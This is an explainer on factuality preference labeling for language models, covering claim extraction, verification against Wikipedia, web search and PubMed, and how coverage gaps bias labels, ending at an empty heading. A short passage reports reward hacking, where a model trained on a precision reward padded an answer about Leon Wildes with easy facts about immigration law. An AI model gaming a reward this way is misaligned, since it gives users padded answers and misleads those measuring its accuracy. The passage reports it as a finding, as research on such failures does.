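# Knowledge sources and unverifiable claims in factuality preference labeling

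## How does a reference source turn sampled answers into preference labels?

Factuality preference labeling makes training data for language models, the programs behind chatbots, by marking one answer as more accurate than another. Developers use these labels to train models to produce fewer hallucinations, the false statements that tend to be mixed with true ones in fluent answers such as biographies or accounts of an illness. People can check the answers, but the work is slow and expensive. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) spent about $4 on each machine-written biography that freelancers checked against Wikipedia, because an average biography contained 26 to 41 separate facts, depending on the system that wrote it. Factuality labeling instead uses software to look up each statement in a reference source, such as Wikipedia, web search results or a specialist collection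 of medical papers, and score the answer by what it finds.

### The pipeline

The starting point is FactTune, the method introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). It used small models (Llama models with 7 billion parameters), and later projects have replaced nearly every component but largely kept the order of the steps.

1. **Sample answers.** The researchers put one prompt, say "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", to the model several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
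2. **Extract claims.** A second model, GPT-3.5 in FactTune, breaks each answer into claims: short factual statements that each carry one piece of information. A sentence that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist born in Paris in 1951 yields one claim about the instrument, one about the city and one about the year.
3. **Retrieve evidence.** A search component pulls passages from the reference source that bear on the claim. FactTune looks in the Wikipedia article about the person or illness.
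4. **Get a verdict.** A verifier, again a language model, reads the claim beside the evidence and judges whether the evidence supports it. For Ma, Wikipedia bears out Paris and contradicts the flute, since he plays the cello.
5. **Compute a score.** FactTune uses factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. With T claims in the answer and S of them supported, the score is S/T, so an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 gets 0.75.
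6. **Compare answers to the same prompt.** The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one. The two answers together form a preference pair, which is the finished training example.

The last step compares only answers to the same prompt. A biography of a little-known poet is compared only with other biographies of that poet, so it can't be ranked below a biography of an easier subject.

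FactTune ran this on two sets of prompts. For biographies, Tian and colleagues took 355 well-known people and sampled 10 short biographies of each. For medicine they took 200 common conditions, wrote 6 questions about each with GPT-3.5, and sampled 6 answers per question. They then formed every possible pair of answers to a prompt and kept all pairs with unequal scores, however small the difference. Ten biographies make 45 pairs and six answers make 15, so the 296 people and 150 conditions in the training portion could give at most 13,320 and 13,500 pairs before the ties went out. (A second version of FactTune does without a source and scores each claim by the model's own confidence in it.)

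In a pilot study, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sampled 10 biographies for each of 495 people from Llama-2 7B. It compared all 45 pairs per person and discarded ties, leaving at most 22,275 pairs. It scored the biographies with Min and colleagues' evaluator, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The main experiment, on general instructions, used its own checker, built over a copy of Wikipedia dated December 20, 2021. It sampled four answers per instruction and kept only the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones, dropping the pair if their ratings for following the instruction differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Using every pair with a factuality gap of at least 0.2 instead raised the number of pairs from 3,315 to 5,126 but brought no clear gain in accuracy.

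In the pilot, Lin and colleagues also found a reason to use only answers the model writes without retrieved documents. They tried letting the model consult such documents, which makes its answers more accurate, and preferring those answers over its unaided ones. The model trained that way scored 23.5% on factual precision, against 41.6% for the model trained on ranked samples of its own unaided answers. They attribute the gap to the first method rewarding a model for asserting things it does not know.

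Min and colleagues' automatic estimate of a system's average score came within 2 points of the human figure, but they caution that individual verdicts are less reliable, and a preference pair depends on two individual answers. In a test closer to the labeling task, Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found and compared that ranking with one from human annotators. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.34 for the version they adopted. The labels are therefore right more often than not, but they are noisy even before accounting for the limits of the source.

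### What happens to the verdicts afterwards

Preference pairs are usually used for direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair, DPO compares how probable the current model and the frozen copy make each answer, then adjusts the current model so that the ratio of these probabilities grows for the better answer relative to the worse one. Older methods first trained a separate reward model on the rankings, then had the language model write new answers for it to score. DPO skips both stages and learns from a fixed set of pairs. It uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair scored 0.80 against 0.79 counts as much as one scored 0.90 against 0.30. When scores are that close, a doubtful verdict on one claim can decide which answer the model is trained to prefer.

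Some later projects therefore filter their pairs. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled 10 answers per prompt and kept only the pair with the widest gap in factual precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the answers' lengths differed by no more than about 10%. They limited the length difference because accurate answers tend to be shorter, and DPO would otherwise teach the model to write shorter answers. They dropped prompts with no qualifying pair, which left roughly 3,700 pairs from 4,000 prompts.

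The same verdicts can also label answers one at a time. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) marked an answer as desirable if its score passed a fixed threshold of 0.75 and as undesirable otherwise, then trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs no pairs. The score was F1@100, which combines factual precision with a recall term that reaches its maximum at 100 claims, so a model cannot score well by stating one safe fact. The recall formula printed in *FactAlign* counts all claims, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which reran the method, counts only supported claims. An answer with 64 supported claims out of 80 scores 0.80 by the first formula and 0.71 by the second, so it gets opposite labels. Amatya and colleagues also describe the threshold as the model's own mean score, which would make the label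 depend on how well the model usually scores.

Huang and Chen also applied the idea to single sentences, with a stricter rule that a sentence counts as desirable only if the source supports every claim in it.

The third use drops labels and uses the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers during training and shifts towards those that score well. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so answers above the average become more probable and those below it less so. Answers to the same prompt are still compared, but in a group instead of a pair. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, they give no training signal, just as a tied pair gives none.

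For this purpose Chen and colleagues used a reward with three parts. Written with S and T as above, it is

S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·J,

where J is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. The second and third terms are there because precision alone is easy to exploit. In an early run, the model met the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" with one line saying that he was an immigration attorney, followed by a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

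Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), by contrast, use a binary reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. They skip claim extraction altogether. They describe a correct answer as one whose every statement the evidence supports, but their rule doesn't penalize a statement that is absent from all the pages. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both reward designs as its two reinforcement-learning baselines. Amatya and colleagues, after rerunning five methods on one shared model, doubt that any of this makes models more accurate.

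### What a verdict can be

A claim is supported if the evidence states or implies it, and refuted if the evidence contradicts it. An unverifiable claim is one that the chosen source neither supports nor refutes, though another source might. Min and colleagues found one in a biography of the actor Kang Ji-hwan, which said he had donated money to various charities over the years. His Wikipedia page does not mention this, but a Korean newspaper archive might. The total number of claims is T = S + R + U, where S, R and U are the numbers of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims.

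Uncheckable statements are opinions, private experiences and vague remarks that no source could settle. The annotation guidelines of *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, give "Ohio is the best state" as an example, because nobody can tell what "best" refers to. It is not always obvious which statements are uncheckable. *AFaCTA* (2024), a study of how to detect factual claims, counts "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because rankings and surveys bear on it.

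Ideally the extraction step would remove uncheckable statements, since each one left in increases T but cannot increase S. This is difficult in practice. Lin and colleagues noticed that their checker was judging sentences like "Of course.", so they added a classifier to screen out sentences that need no fact check. With the classifier, factual precision on biographies after training was 42.9%, down from 45.0% without it. They think this was probably because the classifier made too many mistakes.

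Many pipelines do not keep these categories apart. The verifiers in FactTune and FactAlign return only two verdicts, supported or not supported, so "not supported" covers everything else. Min and colleagues sorted 30 "not supported" claims from Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 were judged from the whole page, often because the fact did not appear there. Of the rest, 5 were subjective and 5 were irrelevant statements, annotation mistakes or an inconsistency in Wikipedia. Refuted claims made up less than half of the sample, though it is tiny and comes from a single system.

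Min and colleagues classified the 7 page-level cases as contradictions, reasoning that Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. This reasoning is quite convincing for some cases. For example, one biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. The reasoning is weak for Kang's donations, because encyclopedia articles leave out most people's charitable giving.

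Verifiers that can call a claim inconclusive do not have to guess whether it is supported or contradicted, and inconclusive claims are common. Annotators in *VERISCORE* (2024) judged 320 claims against web search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive.

### Where the source enters

A reference source first affects labels by limiting which prompts can be used. Tian and colleagues chose people and medical conditions that have Wikipedia pages, because their scoring method needs an article to check against. They concede that this may rule out niche domains, where good reference texts are hard to find. Lin and colleagues identified fact-based instructions by asking a model whether the answer required "factual knowledge from Wikipedia", so the source helped define which questions counted as factual. For the binary reward, Chen and colleagues searched Google for pages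 related to a known answer to each prompt and discarded prompts for which they retrieved fewer than three documents. This filter is sensible because limited evidence seldom reveals errors, but it also removes subjects with little written about them, so the model gets no factuality training on those subjects, regardless of its answers.

The reference source also affects the verdict on each claim. Huang and Chen judge each claim by whether Wikipedia supports it, which they note is not the same as whether it is true. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from December 20, 2021, so they cannot use it to confirm anything that happened in 2022, however well documented.

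Suppose a model writes two biographies of a provincial architect, with ten claims each. Wikipedia supports seven claims in the first and has nothing on the other three, which concern buildings that only a local newspaper covered. It supports eight claims in the second and refutes two. The second biography is preferred because it has higher factual precision, 0.8 to 0.7, and DPO will push the model towards the answer with two known errors. If the newspaper is added to the source and confirms the three claims about the buildings, the first biography is preferred, 1.0 to 0.8.

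## How much of an answer can Wikipedia or a web search confirm?

In the example of the provincial architect, a single newspaper reversed the label. How often a wider source could do this depends on how much of an answer the narrower one leaves unconfirmed. In the most direct measurement, Amatya and colleagues checked the same machine-written biographies against web results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Web results supported an average of 12.0 claims per answer, while the Wikipedia article supported 5.5. Other comparisons give different results, partly because each method retrieves evidence differently and a verifier can use only the text it is given.

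### Looking up the subject in Wikipedia

Min and colleagues judge claims against a source that readers trust. This works only if the source rarely contradicts itself and the claims are specific enough to have a definite answer. They thought English Wikipedia and biographies met these conditions reasonably well. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. When two freelancers checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system had written it.

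The automatic version of the check prompts a language model with the passages closest to the claim, the claim itself and the question "True or False?" The verdict is whichever of the two words the model assigns the higher probability. A stricter variant also hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well a model that draws on retrieved text can predict it. It accepts the claim only if the claim passes both tests.

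Wikipedia passages bring ChatGPT's acceptance rate much closer to that of human checkers. Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted 82.1% of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, while human checkers found support for 42.5%. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, it accepted 47.6%. On its own biographies, it accepted 90.1% without passages and 65.1% with them, while the human figure was 58.3%. A verifier therefore accepts most claims when it has no source, and still accepts somewhat more than human checkers do when it has one.

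Checking a claim against one article can miss support on another page. In an example from Min and colleagues, Perplexity AI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Arbore's own page does not mention this, but the newspaper's page does. The freelancer marked the claim as unsupported, which Min and colleagues count as an annotation error. An automatic checker that reads only the subject's page would make the same error.

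Wikipedia also contradicts itself occasionally. For the film *Kick* (2014), a table lists one award for Sajid Nadiadwala, as a debut director, while the text mentions various awards and cites a news article that does not support this. A claim that he won several awards could be judged true or false, depending on which passage the search returns.

### Searching the web for each claim

SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, and *VERISCORE* adopts its search step. *VERISCORE* sends the claim itself to Google as the query, keeps up to ten results, and gives the verifier each result's title, link and snippet (the short extract that Google displays under a link). The verifier never opens the pages.

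A claim used as a web search query has to identify its subject. One claim in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty read "His notable film credits include The Game." The pronoun does little harm when the claim is checked against Flaherty's Wikipedia article, but the sentence is useless as a Google query because it names nobody. SAFE therefore has a step that rewrites claims to remove vague references, and then another that discards claims it considers irrelevant. *VERISCORE* drops both steps and has the extraction model read the neighboring sentences, so that the name is in the claim from the start. *VERISCORE* also reports that SAFE's relevance step discarded some checkable claims.

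Human annotators judged whether each search result supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The first result supported or contradicted 35.6% of the claims, and each of the first five did so for more than 30%. Results six to nine each did so for 27% to 29% of claims, and the share dropped sharply only at the tenth, to 13.3%. A checker that reads only three results to save money is therefore likely to miss a good deal of evidence.

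Search snippets work best on claims that resemble encyclopedia sentences. *VERISCORE* examines 80 claims that GPT-4o made in explanations for lay readers and in continuations of recent non-fiction books, half of them supported and half not. One supported claim was that Indigenous women in Australia gained full voting rights much later than others, and a snippet gave both the year (1962) and the delay (six decades). No search result directly contradicted any of the unsupported claims, but no single result mentioned all the parts of any of them either. For example, GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers.

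Longer claims make this worse. Claims from the lay explanations averaged 12 words, against 7 for those from Min and colleagues' biographies. Shortening them doesn't always help, because the connection between two facts may be the part that needs checking. For example, one claim was that winning a 1968 championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without showing whether one led to the other. Other claims, such as one that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, would take many documents to assess. A bigger index of pages does not solve these cases if the verifier sees only a few lines of each.

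### What each source gives up

A downloaded copy of Wikipedia doesn't change, so anyone with the same file can repeat the check and get the same passages. The quality of the text is also fairly consistent across articles. The drawback is that the copy lacks later information. Huang and Chen's copy, for example, dates from 2021.

Google's results can include yesterday's news, but they change from one run to the next, and a page that settled a claim during labeling may have moved or disappeared when someone tries to reproduce the label. Search engines also rank sources of very different reliability, such as government statistics, fan sites and shops, in one list, and a snippet gives a verifier little evidence of how trustworthy a page is. Results sometimes conflict, although annotators found this for only 7 of the 320 claims they judged for *VERISCORE*.

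Shared names also make it harder to check claims about people who have had little written about them. Amatya and colleagues told their human annotators to disregard evidence about a different person with the same name. This is fairly easy with a full page to read but much harder with only two lines of text.

Checking claims by web search also takes more lookups than checking them against Wikipedia. An answer with 28 claims needs 28 searches if each claim is checked separately, so ten sampled answers to one prompt need about 280. With Wikipedia, one article can be used to check all ten answers. This is probably one reason the researchers in early preference-labeling projects chose Wikipedia, even though they would have liked broader coverage.

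### How many subjects each source covers

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, measured coverage on subjects that a model had picked itself. They had GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with the subjects that each new article linked to. These could include subjects that Wikipedia lacks. They then audited a random sample of 1,000 articles.

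A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from each article and later verifies them. The evidence comes from a search for the subject's name alone. This keeps the article from influencing which evidence is used to check its own claims, as it could if the claims were the search queries. However, the search doesn't target the particular event or place that a claim mentions.

The check has two tiers. In the first, the program fetches the subject's complete Wikipedia article. In the second, it searches the web, excluding Wikipedia, its sister sites, social media, online shops and an AI answer engine, and joins the text of up to three pages. Saeed and Razniewski scored 133 web domains by hand from 0 to 100 to decide which pages qualify. The encyclopedia Britannica gets 100, Reuters 94 and the health site WebMD 72. The program fetches a page in full only if it scores at least 60.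 Unlisted addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org get 70 and pass, while all other unlisted addresses get 35 and fail.

The verifier is instructed never to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. The software overrides any refutation whose explanation gives this as the reason, which happened to 2.3% of the initial refutations. Under these rules, the claim about Kang Ji-hwan's donations, which Min and colleagues classed as a contradiction, would be labeled unverifiable. A human annotator agreed with 88% of 99 sampled Wikipedia verdicts. The corresponding check on the web tier covered 30 claims, too few to say much about that tier's accuracy.

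| Evidence | Subjects tried | With usable evidence | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 1,000 | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Web pages without Wikipedia | 1,000 | 779 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Web pages, only subjects absent from Wikipedia | 433 | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The percentages in the table are averages over only the subjects with usable evidence. If the other subjects are included and counted as having no confirmed claims, Wikipedia alone would confirm about 39% of the claims in an average article from this sample (68.4% for the 567 subjects it covers and nothing for the other 433). Using web pages for the subjects that Wikipedia lacks raises this to about 57%. The remaining 122 subjects, roughly one in eight, have no usable evidence of either kind, and Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that leaving them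 out probably biases the web figures towards better-documented subjects.

Refuted claims are so rare that they barely affect the scores. LLMpedia's website, under *Factuality Evaluation*, lists 254 refutations among 32,868 verdicts for the full audit of 2,010 subjects, which combines the random sample with a set of articles sorted by their distance from the starting topic. In a labeling pipeline, nearly all the difference in factual precision between two such answers would therefore come from claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Saeed and Razniewski interpret the pattern as a coverage problem, since the refuted share stays below 2% even where more than 40% of claims are unverifiable. That is plausible, but refutations would also be rare if the model invented details too minor for any source to contradict.

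When a subject has a good Wikipedia article, three reputable web pages found by name tend to support fewer claims than the article does. Of the 567 subjects with a Wikipedia page in the table, 468 also had usable web pages. The web pages supported about 56% of claims on average for those 468, while Wikipedia supported 68% for all 567. The two groups differ slightly, but the gap also appears in a cleaner comparison on 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia titles, where the Wikipedia article supported 86.0% of claims in GPT-5-mini's new articles and the web pages supported 76.3%.

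The design probably pushes the numbers upwards in two ways. First, GPT-5-mini's articles averaged close to 900 words, so ten claims cover only part of an article, and an extraction model asked for so few may well pick the prominent ones. Second, the choice of subjects matters. Saeed and Razniewski repeated the exercise with two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, writing about 120,000 articles with each. Wikipedia had pages for 94% of the subjects that all three models chose, but for only 71% to 72% of the subjects in samples drawn separately from each model's articles. A benchmark made up of the most obvious subjects will therefore overstate how much can be checked against Wikipedia.

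### The same claims against both sources

Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims against Wikipedia and web search results, using the same verifier for both. The claims came from biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and by versions of it that they had trained for factuality with five published methods. For the web, they used the procedure from *VERISCORE* with ten results per claim. For Wikipedia, they split the subject's article from a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia into 25-word windows and picked the best matches with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The comparison covers 489 people who have a Wikipedia article and about whom every model gave an answer.

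The figures of 12.0 and 5.5 supported claims per answer are for the untrained model, whose average factual precision fell from 0.351 with the web to 0.140 with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and nearly all the claims it did support also had web support.

The two sources gave the same verdict on 73% of the untrained model's claims. Combined with the averages, this implies that of the 27.6 claims in a typical answer, roughly 5 had support from both sources, 7 from the web only, 0.5 from Wikipedia only, and 15, more than half, from neither. The web therefore supported more than twice as many claims as Wikipedia. Many of the 15 unsupported claims are presumably false, since a model this small knows little about most of the people, but the counts can't separate them from true claims that no search result covered.

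Some of the 7 web-only claims are probably padding rather than gaps in Wikipedia, like the facts about immigration law in the answer on Leon Wildes, which are easy to confirm on the web but unnecessary in an article about him. When Amatya and colleagues had a model filter out irrelevant claims, the untrained model's web-supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6 per answer. That suggests padding makes up at most about 1.4 of the 7.

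A larger part may come from the search within the article. BM25 relies on shared words and can miss a passage that states the same fact differently, and a 25-word window may lack the name or date needed to understand it. In a small audit by hand, two annotators saw up to ten passages from the article. Where they agreed with each other, they upheld only 78% of the "unsupported" Wikipedia verdicts. The procedure also ignores the rest of Wikipedia, so it would miss Arbore's job at *Românul* just as the freelancer did. The two-fifths figure is best read as what a simple search of one article can confirm, and a better search of all of Wikipedia would confirm more.

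Using all of Wikipedia seems to bring the results closer to those from the web. Amatya and colleagues also tested the released version of Huang and Chen's model on 190 prompts on general topics. It beat the model it was trained from by 2.68 points on F1@100 with evidence from the web, and by 3.13 points with evidence from an index of 33 million passages from the December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The choice of source made little difference to the conclusion, though the test compared only two models and the gap between them was small with either source.

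On the biographies, the choice of source did affect whether training appeared to improve factual precision. When checked against the web, the version trained with Lin and colleagues' method scored 0.338 and the one trained with the three-part reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* scored 0.342, both slightly below the untrained model's 0.351. When checked against Wikipedia, both scored above the untrained model, and the difference was statistically significant for the three-part reward. As Amatya and colleagues conclude, the source affected the scores more than the training method did. Switching from the web to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points, while the trained versions, excluding one that answered in a word or two, differed by at most 7 points on web-based precision.

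The choice of source probably affects individual labels even more than it affects these averages over hundreds of answers, because each preference pair contains only two answers.

The two studies disagree about which source confirms more because they search differently. Amatya and colleagues search for each claim and read ten results, while Saeed and Razniewski search once for the subject's name, read at most three pages and block Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* describes no such block, so its search can return the subject's Wikipedia page among the ten results, which would explain why the web confirmed almost everything that Wikipedia did. For labeling, a claim-by-claim web search is therefore close to Wikipedia plus other pages, whereas a curated list without Wikipedia is a different source with different gaps.

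### Who and what is missing from Wikipedia

The 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page are probably not a random sample. Saeed and Razniewski point to Wikipedia's known skews towards men and the West and its thin coverage of the Global South. They don't quantify the gender gap, but they cite an earlier project that built a database from a language model's own knowledge and found a larger share of women in it than in Wikipedia. If that is typical, models will write about a fair number of women whose biographies a Wikipedia-based pipeline can't score.

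Wikipedia's coverage varied by topic when Saeed and Razniewski had each model write articles on subjects related to the US civil rights movement, ancient Babylon or Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. In DeepSeek's articles, 83.0% of the civil rights subjects had a Wikipedia page, compared with 75.7% for Babylon and 70.3% for Dutch colonization. Even among subjects with a page, Wikipedia could not settle 24.8% of claims on Dutch colonization, compared with 17.4% on civil rights. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the difference to weaker coverage of a subject outside the English-speaking world, though three topics are too few to rule out other explanations.

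Their list of trusted web domains has a similar slant. It classes 17 domains as wire services, of which 14 belong to British or American outlets and the other three to Al Jazeera, Deutsche Welle and France 24. The government sites are mostly American, with a few from Britain, the European Union and international bodies such as the World Bank. A regional paper in Kenya or South Korea with an ordinary .com address scores 35 and is dropped, so it is hard to filter for quality this way without also filtering by region. The pipeline would therefore exclude the Korean newspaper archive that might confirm Kang Ji-hwan's donations, although an unrestricted Google search could find it.

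How much Wikipedia can confirm also depends on language, because nearly all of these projects use the English edition and most other editions are small. *FactNet* (2026), a database that links facts to text in Wikipedia's language editions, groups 316 languages by the size of their Wikipedia as of November 2025. The 71 languages with at least 100,000 articles account for 84.3% of its evidence entries. The 94 languages with 10,000 to 100,000 articles account for 12.8%, and the 151 languages with fewer than 10,000 articles, nearly half of the 316, account for 2.9%.

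Wikipedia's language editions also differ in what they report about the same subject. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the checker of Min and colleagues to compare summaries from various language editions with the English edition. English summaries score between 90% and 100%, so the checker makes some mistakes even when the source contains the exact text. Summaries in other languages score much lower. Some of them may contain errors, but many probably include information that the English page leaves out. A model that gave a correct answer based on the Korean article would lose points in the same way.

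Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, tested whether other language editions of Wikipedia could replace the English one for checking facts. They covered nine languages and translated all the text into English before checking it. The translation introduced little error. When they translated biographies that Min and colleagues' freelancers had already checked into eight other languages and back, the automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 to 0.84 for every language.

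The reference source mattered more. For 157 of the same people, Shafayat and colleagues replaced the English article with a translated article from another edition and measured how far the resulting score was from the human one. The error was close to zero with English Wikipedia, fairly low with the French, Spanish and German editions, and higher with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. It shrank steadily as the articles got longer. Combining the articles from the Asian-language editions reduced the error to 0.2, similar to a single large European edition, and combining all the editions except English reduced it to nearly zero. Combining editions can therefore help when several of them cover a subject, but not when the subject is a local politician with one short article in one language.

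The test also favors English Wikipedia because the freelancers used that edition to decide which claims were supported. A fact that appears only in the Korean article is unsupported in the human data, so a checker that accepts it from that article is marked wrong. The experiment therefore measures how closely other editions reproduce the English verdicts. It also leaves out the people for whom those editions would be most useful, since all 157 people in it have English articles.

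Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. The biographies of North American and European leaders scored higher for accuracy in all the languages tested. Some of that gap is very likely real, since the models' training data contains more about these leaders. Some of it may arise because English articles about the other leaders are shorter and so support fewer of the true claims about them.

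The pages that Wikipedia's editors cite suggest that adding web pages in other languages would be a limited remedy. *MegaWika* (2023) counts the languages of the web pages cited by 50 Wikipedia editions. In the English edition, 11% of the citations to web pages lead to pages in other languages, more than 2 million in all. In the other 49 editions combined, 48% lead to English pages, 33% to pages in the edition's own language and 19% to pages in some other language. In small editions such as Xhosa, Pashto and Khmer, nearly 90% lead to English pages. Habit may be part of the reason, since *WikiGap* (2025) cites research showing that editors of smaller editions commonly treat English Wikipedia as neutral and complete, and argues that this draws readers and volunteers away from the other editions.

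Shafayat and colleagues used only Wikipedia as a reference, so their results don't show whether a Google search in Korean or Bengali would have confirmed more of an answer than the Wikipedia edition in that language did. A Korean search seems likely to have confirmed more, since Korean has a large press. In the smallest languages, a search may find little. According to *MegaWika*, the Xhosa edition of Wikipedia cites no web pages in Xhosa.

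## Does a specialist corpus do better on specialist questions?

Even for biographies, a search of the subject's Wikipedia article confirmed only two fifths of the claims that Amatya and colleagues could confirm on the web. Questions about drugs, contracts or laboratory findings are harder to check against a general source because the answers depend on technical detail. Developers can instead use a specialist corpus, which is a collection of documents from one field, such as research papers, drug labels or court decisions. Most of the evidence on whether this helps comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Medical papers are slightly better than Wikipedia for checking technical claims, but Wikipedia is better for everyday health questions. Improving the search of the same papers can also help more than changing the source.

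### Why general sources leave specialist claims open

The most obvious gap in encyclopedias is detail. Editors write the articles for general readers, so an article on a drug may explain what it treats without giving the dose for a child or someone with kidney disease. Automated web searches miss such details too. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked 661 claims from ChatGPT's answers against five web passages that a program had found for each claim. The passages were enough to judge 439 claims but not the other 222. After searching by hand, the annotators judged 125 of those 222 to be true, and these concerned specialist knowledge or little-known facts about a country, company or person.

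Specialist claims also tend to come with conditions, which the extraction step can lose. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical advice in *MedScore*. One sentence began "If the tests are rare or uncommon" and went on to suggest seeing a specialist. The extraction method of Min and colleagues, designed for biographies, turned it into separate claims that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon, and that someone may recommend a specialist. The answer never asserted the first two. Annotators found only 14 of the 75 claims that this method drew from three medical answers valid. Huang and colleagues' version for medicine produced 39 claims, of which 28 were valid.

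Legal text has the same problem. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), a study of errors in legal AI, compares two kinds of contract claim. A program can check a liability cap of $5,000,000 by comparing two numbers. To check a supplier's promise to compensate a buyer only for products made before a certain date, with exceptions in another section, it has to match the obligation, the exceptions, the products and the date. The only useful reference is the contract itself, which no encyclopedia contains.

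Much of the detail in medical research is in the full text of papers, and publishers charge for access to many of them. PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical research, offers abstracts for free. Vladika and Matthes (2024) searched 20.6 million of these abstracts in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*. If a paper reports the result for patients over 75 only in a table, a verifier that reads only the abstract cannot confirm it.

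Even when evidence is available, studies may disagree. Vladika and Matthes checked the claim that ginkgo extract relieves tinnitus (ringing in the ears). PubMed returned a 1998 paper that described ginkgo as a treatment, and the verifier accepted the claim. Wikipedia's article cited systematic reviews, which pool the available studies and had found no evidence that it works.

Trials that find no significant effect are hard to classify. In such trials, the data did not clearly separate the treatment from the placebo. This is good evidence against a useful benefit if the trial was large, but a small trial could easily miss one. The datasets do not treat these results consistently. For example, one trial found no significant difference between a capsaicin patch and a placebo for neck pain, and the dataset that Vladika and Matthes used treats the claim that such patches help as refuted. A stricter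 verifier could reasonably call the claim unverifiable.

Some claims can never be settled by a randomized trial. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, counts a claim as verifiable by randomized trial only if researchers could practically and ethically run one. Researchers could not ethically assign pregnant women to smoke, so claims about the harms of smoking during pregnancy have to rest on other kinds of study. A verifier that accepts only trials would leave those claims unresolved.

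### Which medical claims PubMed can settle

Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, examined this with BEAR-Fact, a set of 1,448 claims from 572 tweets. Each claim states a relation between two things, such as "dantrolene treats malignant hyperthermia". Two annotators, who had no medical training but had labeled medical posts before, searched PubMed for each claim and read the titles and abstracts of the first five results. If those did not settle the claim, they rewrote the search, and they marked the claim unverifiable after three minutes without success.

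People searching a database devoted to the subject found full support for 679 claims (46.9%) and partial support for another 224 (15.5%). They judged 98 claims (about 7%) wholly or partly refuted. Even with this specialist source, they judged the remaining 447 (30.9%) unverifiable.

Most claims that one thing causes, treats or prevents another were supported, while most claims that denied such a link were refuted or unverifiable. This difference was statistically significant for causes and treatments, but too few claims denied prevention to test it there. Claims that something has a bad influence on a condition had similar results to claims that it has a good one, probably because both assert an effect.

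Denials are hard to verify because ruling out an effect takes a large study, and Wührl and colleagues suggest that researchers publish negative results less often. Many of the denials in these tweets may also have been false, so the proportions may not carry over to chatbot answers. But a correct answer that a food does not cause a disease could lose points because nobody has published a paper on it.

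The type of thing a claim mentioned mattered less. Most claims were about a medical condition or a treatment, and for most types the verdicts were split in roughly the same proportions as in the whole set. Of the 98 refuted claims, 88 were about an effect on, or a link to, a medical condition. Wührl and colleagues single out environmental factors as harder to check and doubt that PubMed suits every health topic equally well.

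The annotators also judged whether evidence for the unverifiable claims was likely to exist somewhere. They were confident that it did for about 21% of these claims and that it did not for about 24%, and they could not tell for the rest. Claims in the second group were often too vague or general to check.

The search terms also affected the results. The annotators settled 1,001 claims, but 244 of these required a rewritten search, such as replacing the brand name Tecentriq with its generic name, atezolizumab, or "Rona" with "corona". Without those rewrites, about 48% of all claims would have remained unsettled instead of 31%. Chatbot answers contain less slang than tweets, but they do use brand names and abbreviations.

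### The same claims against different sources

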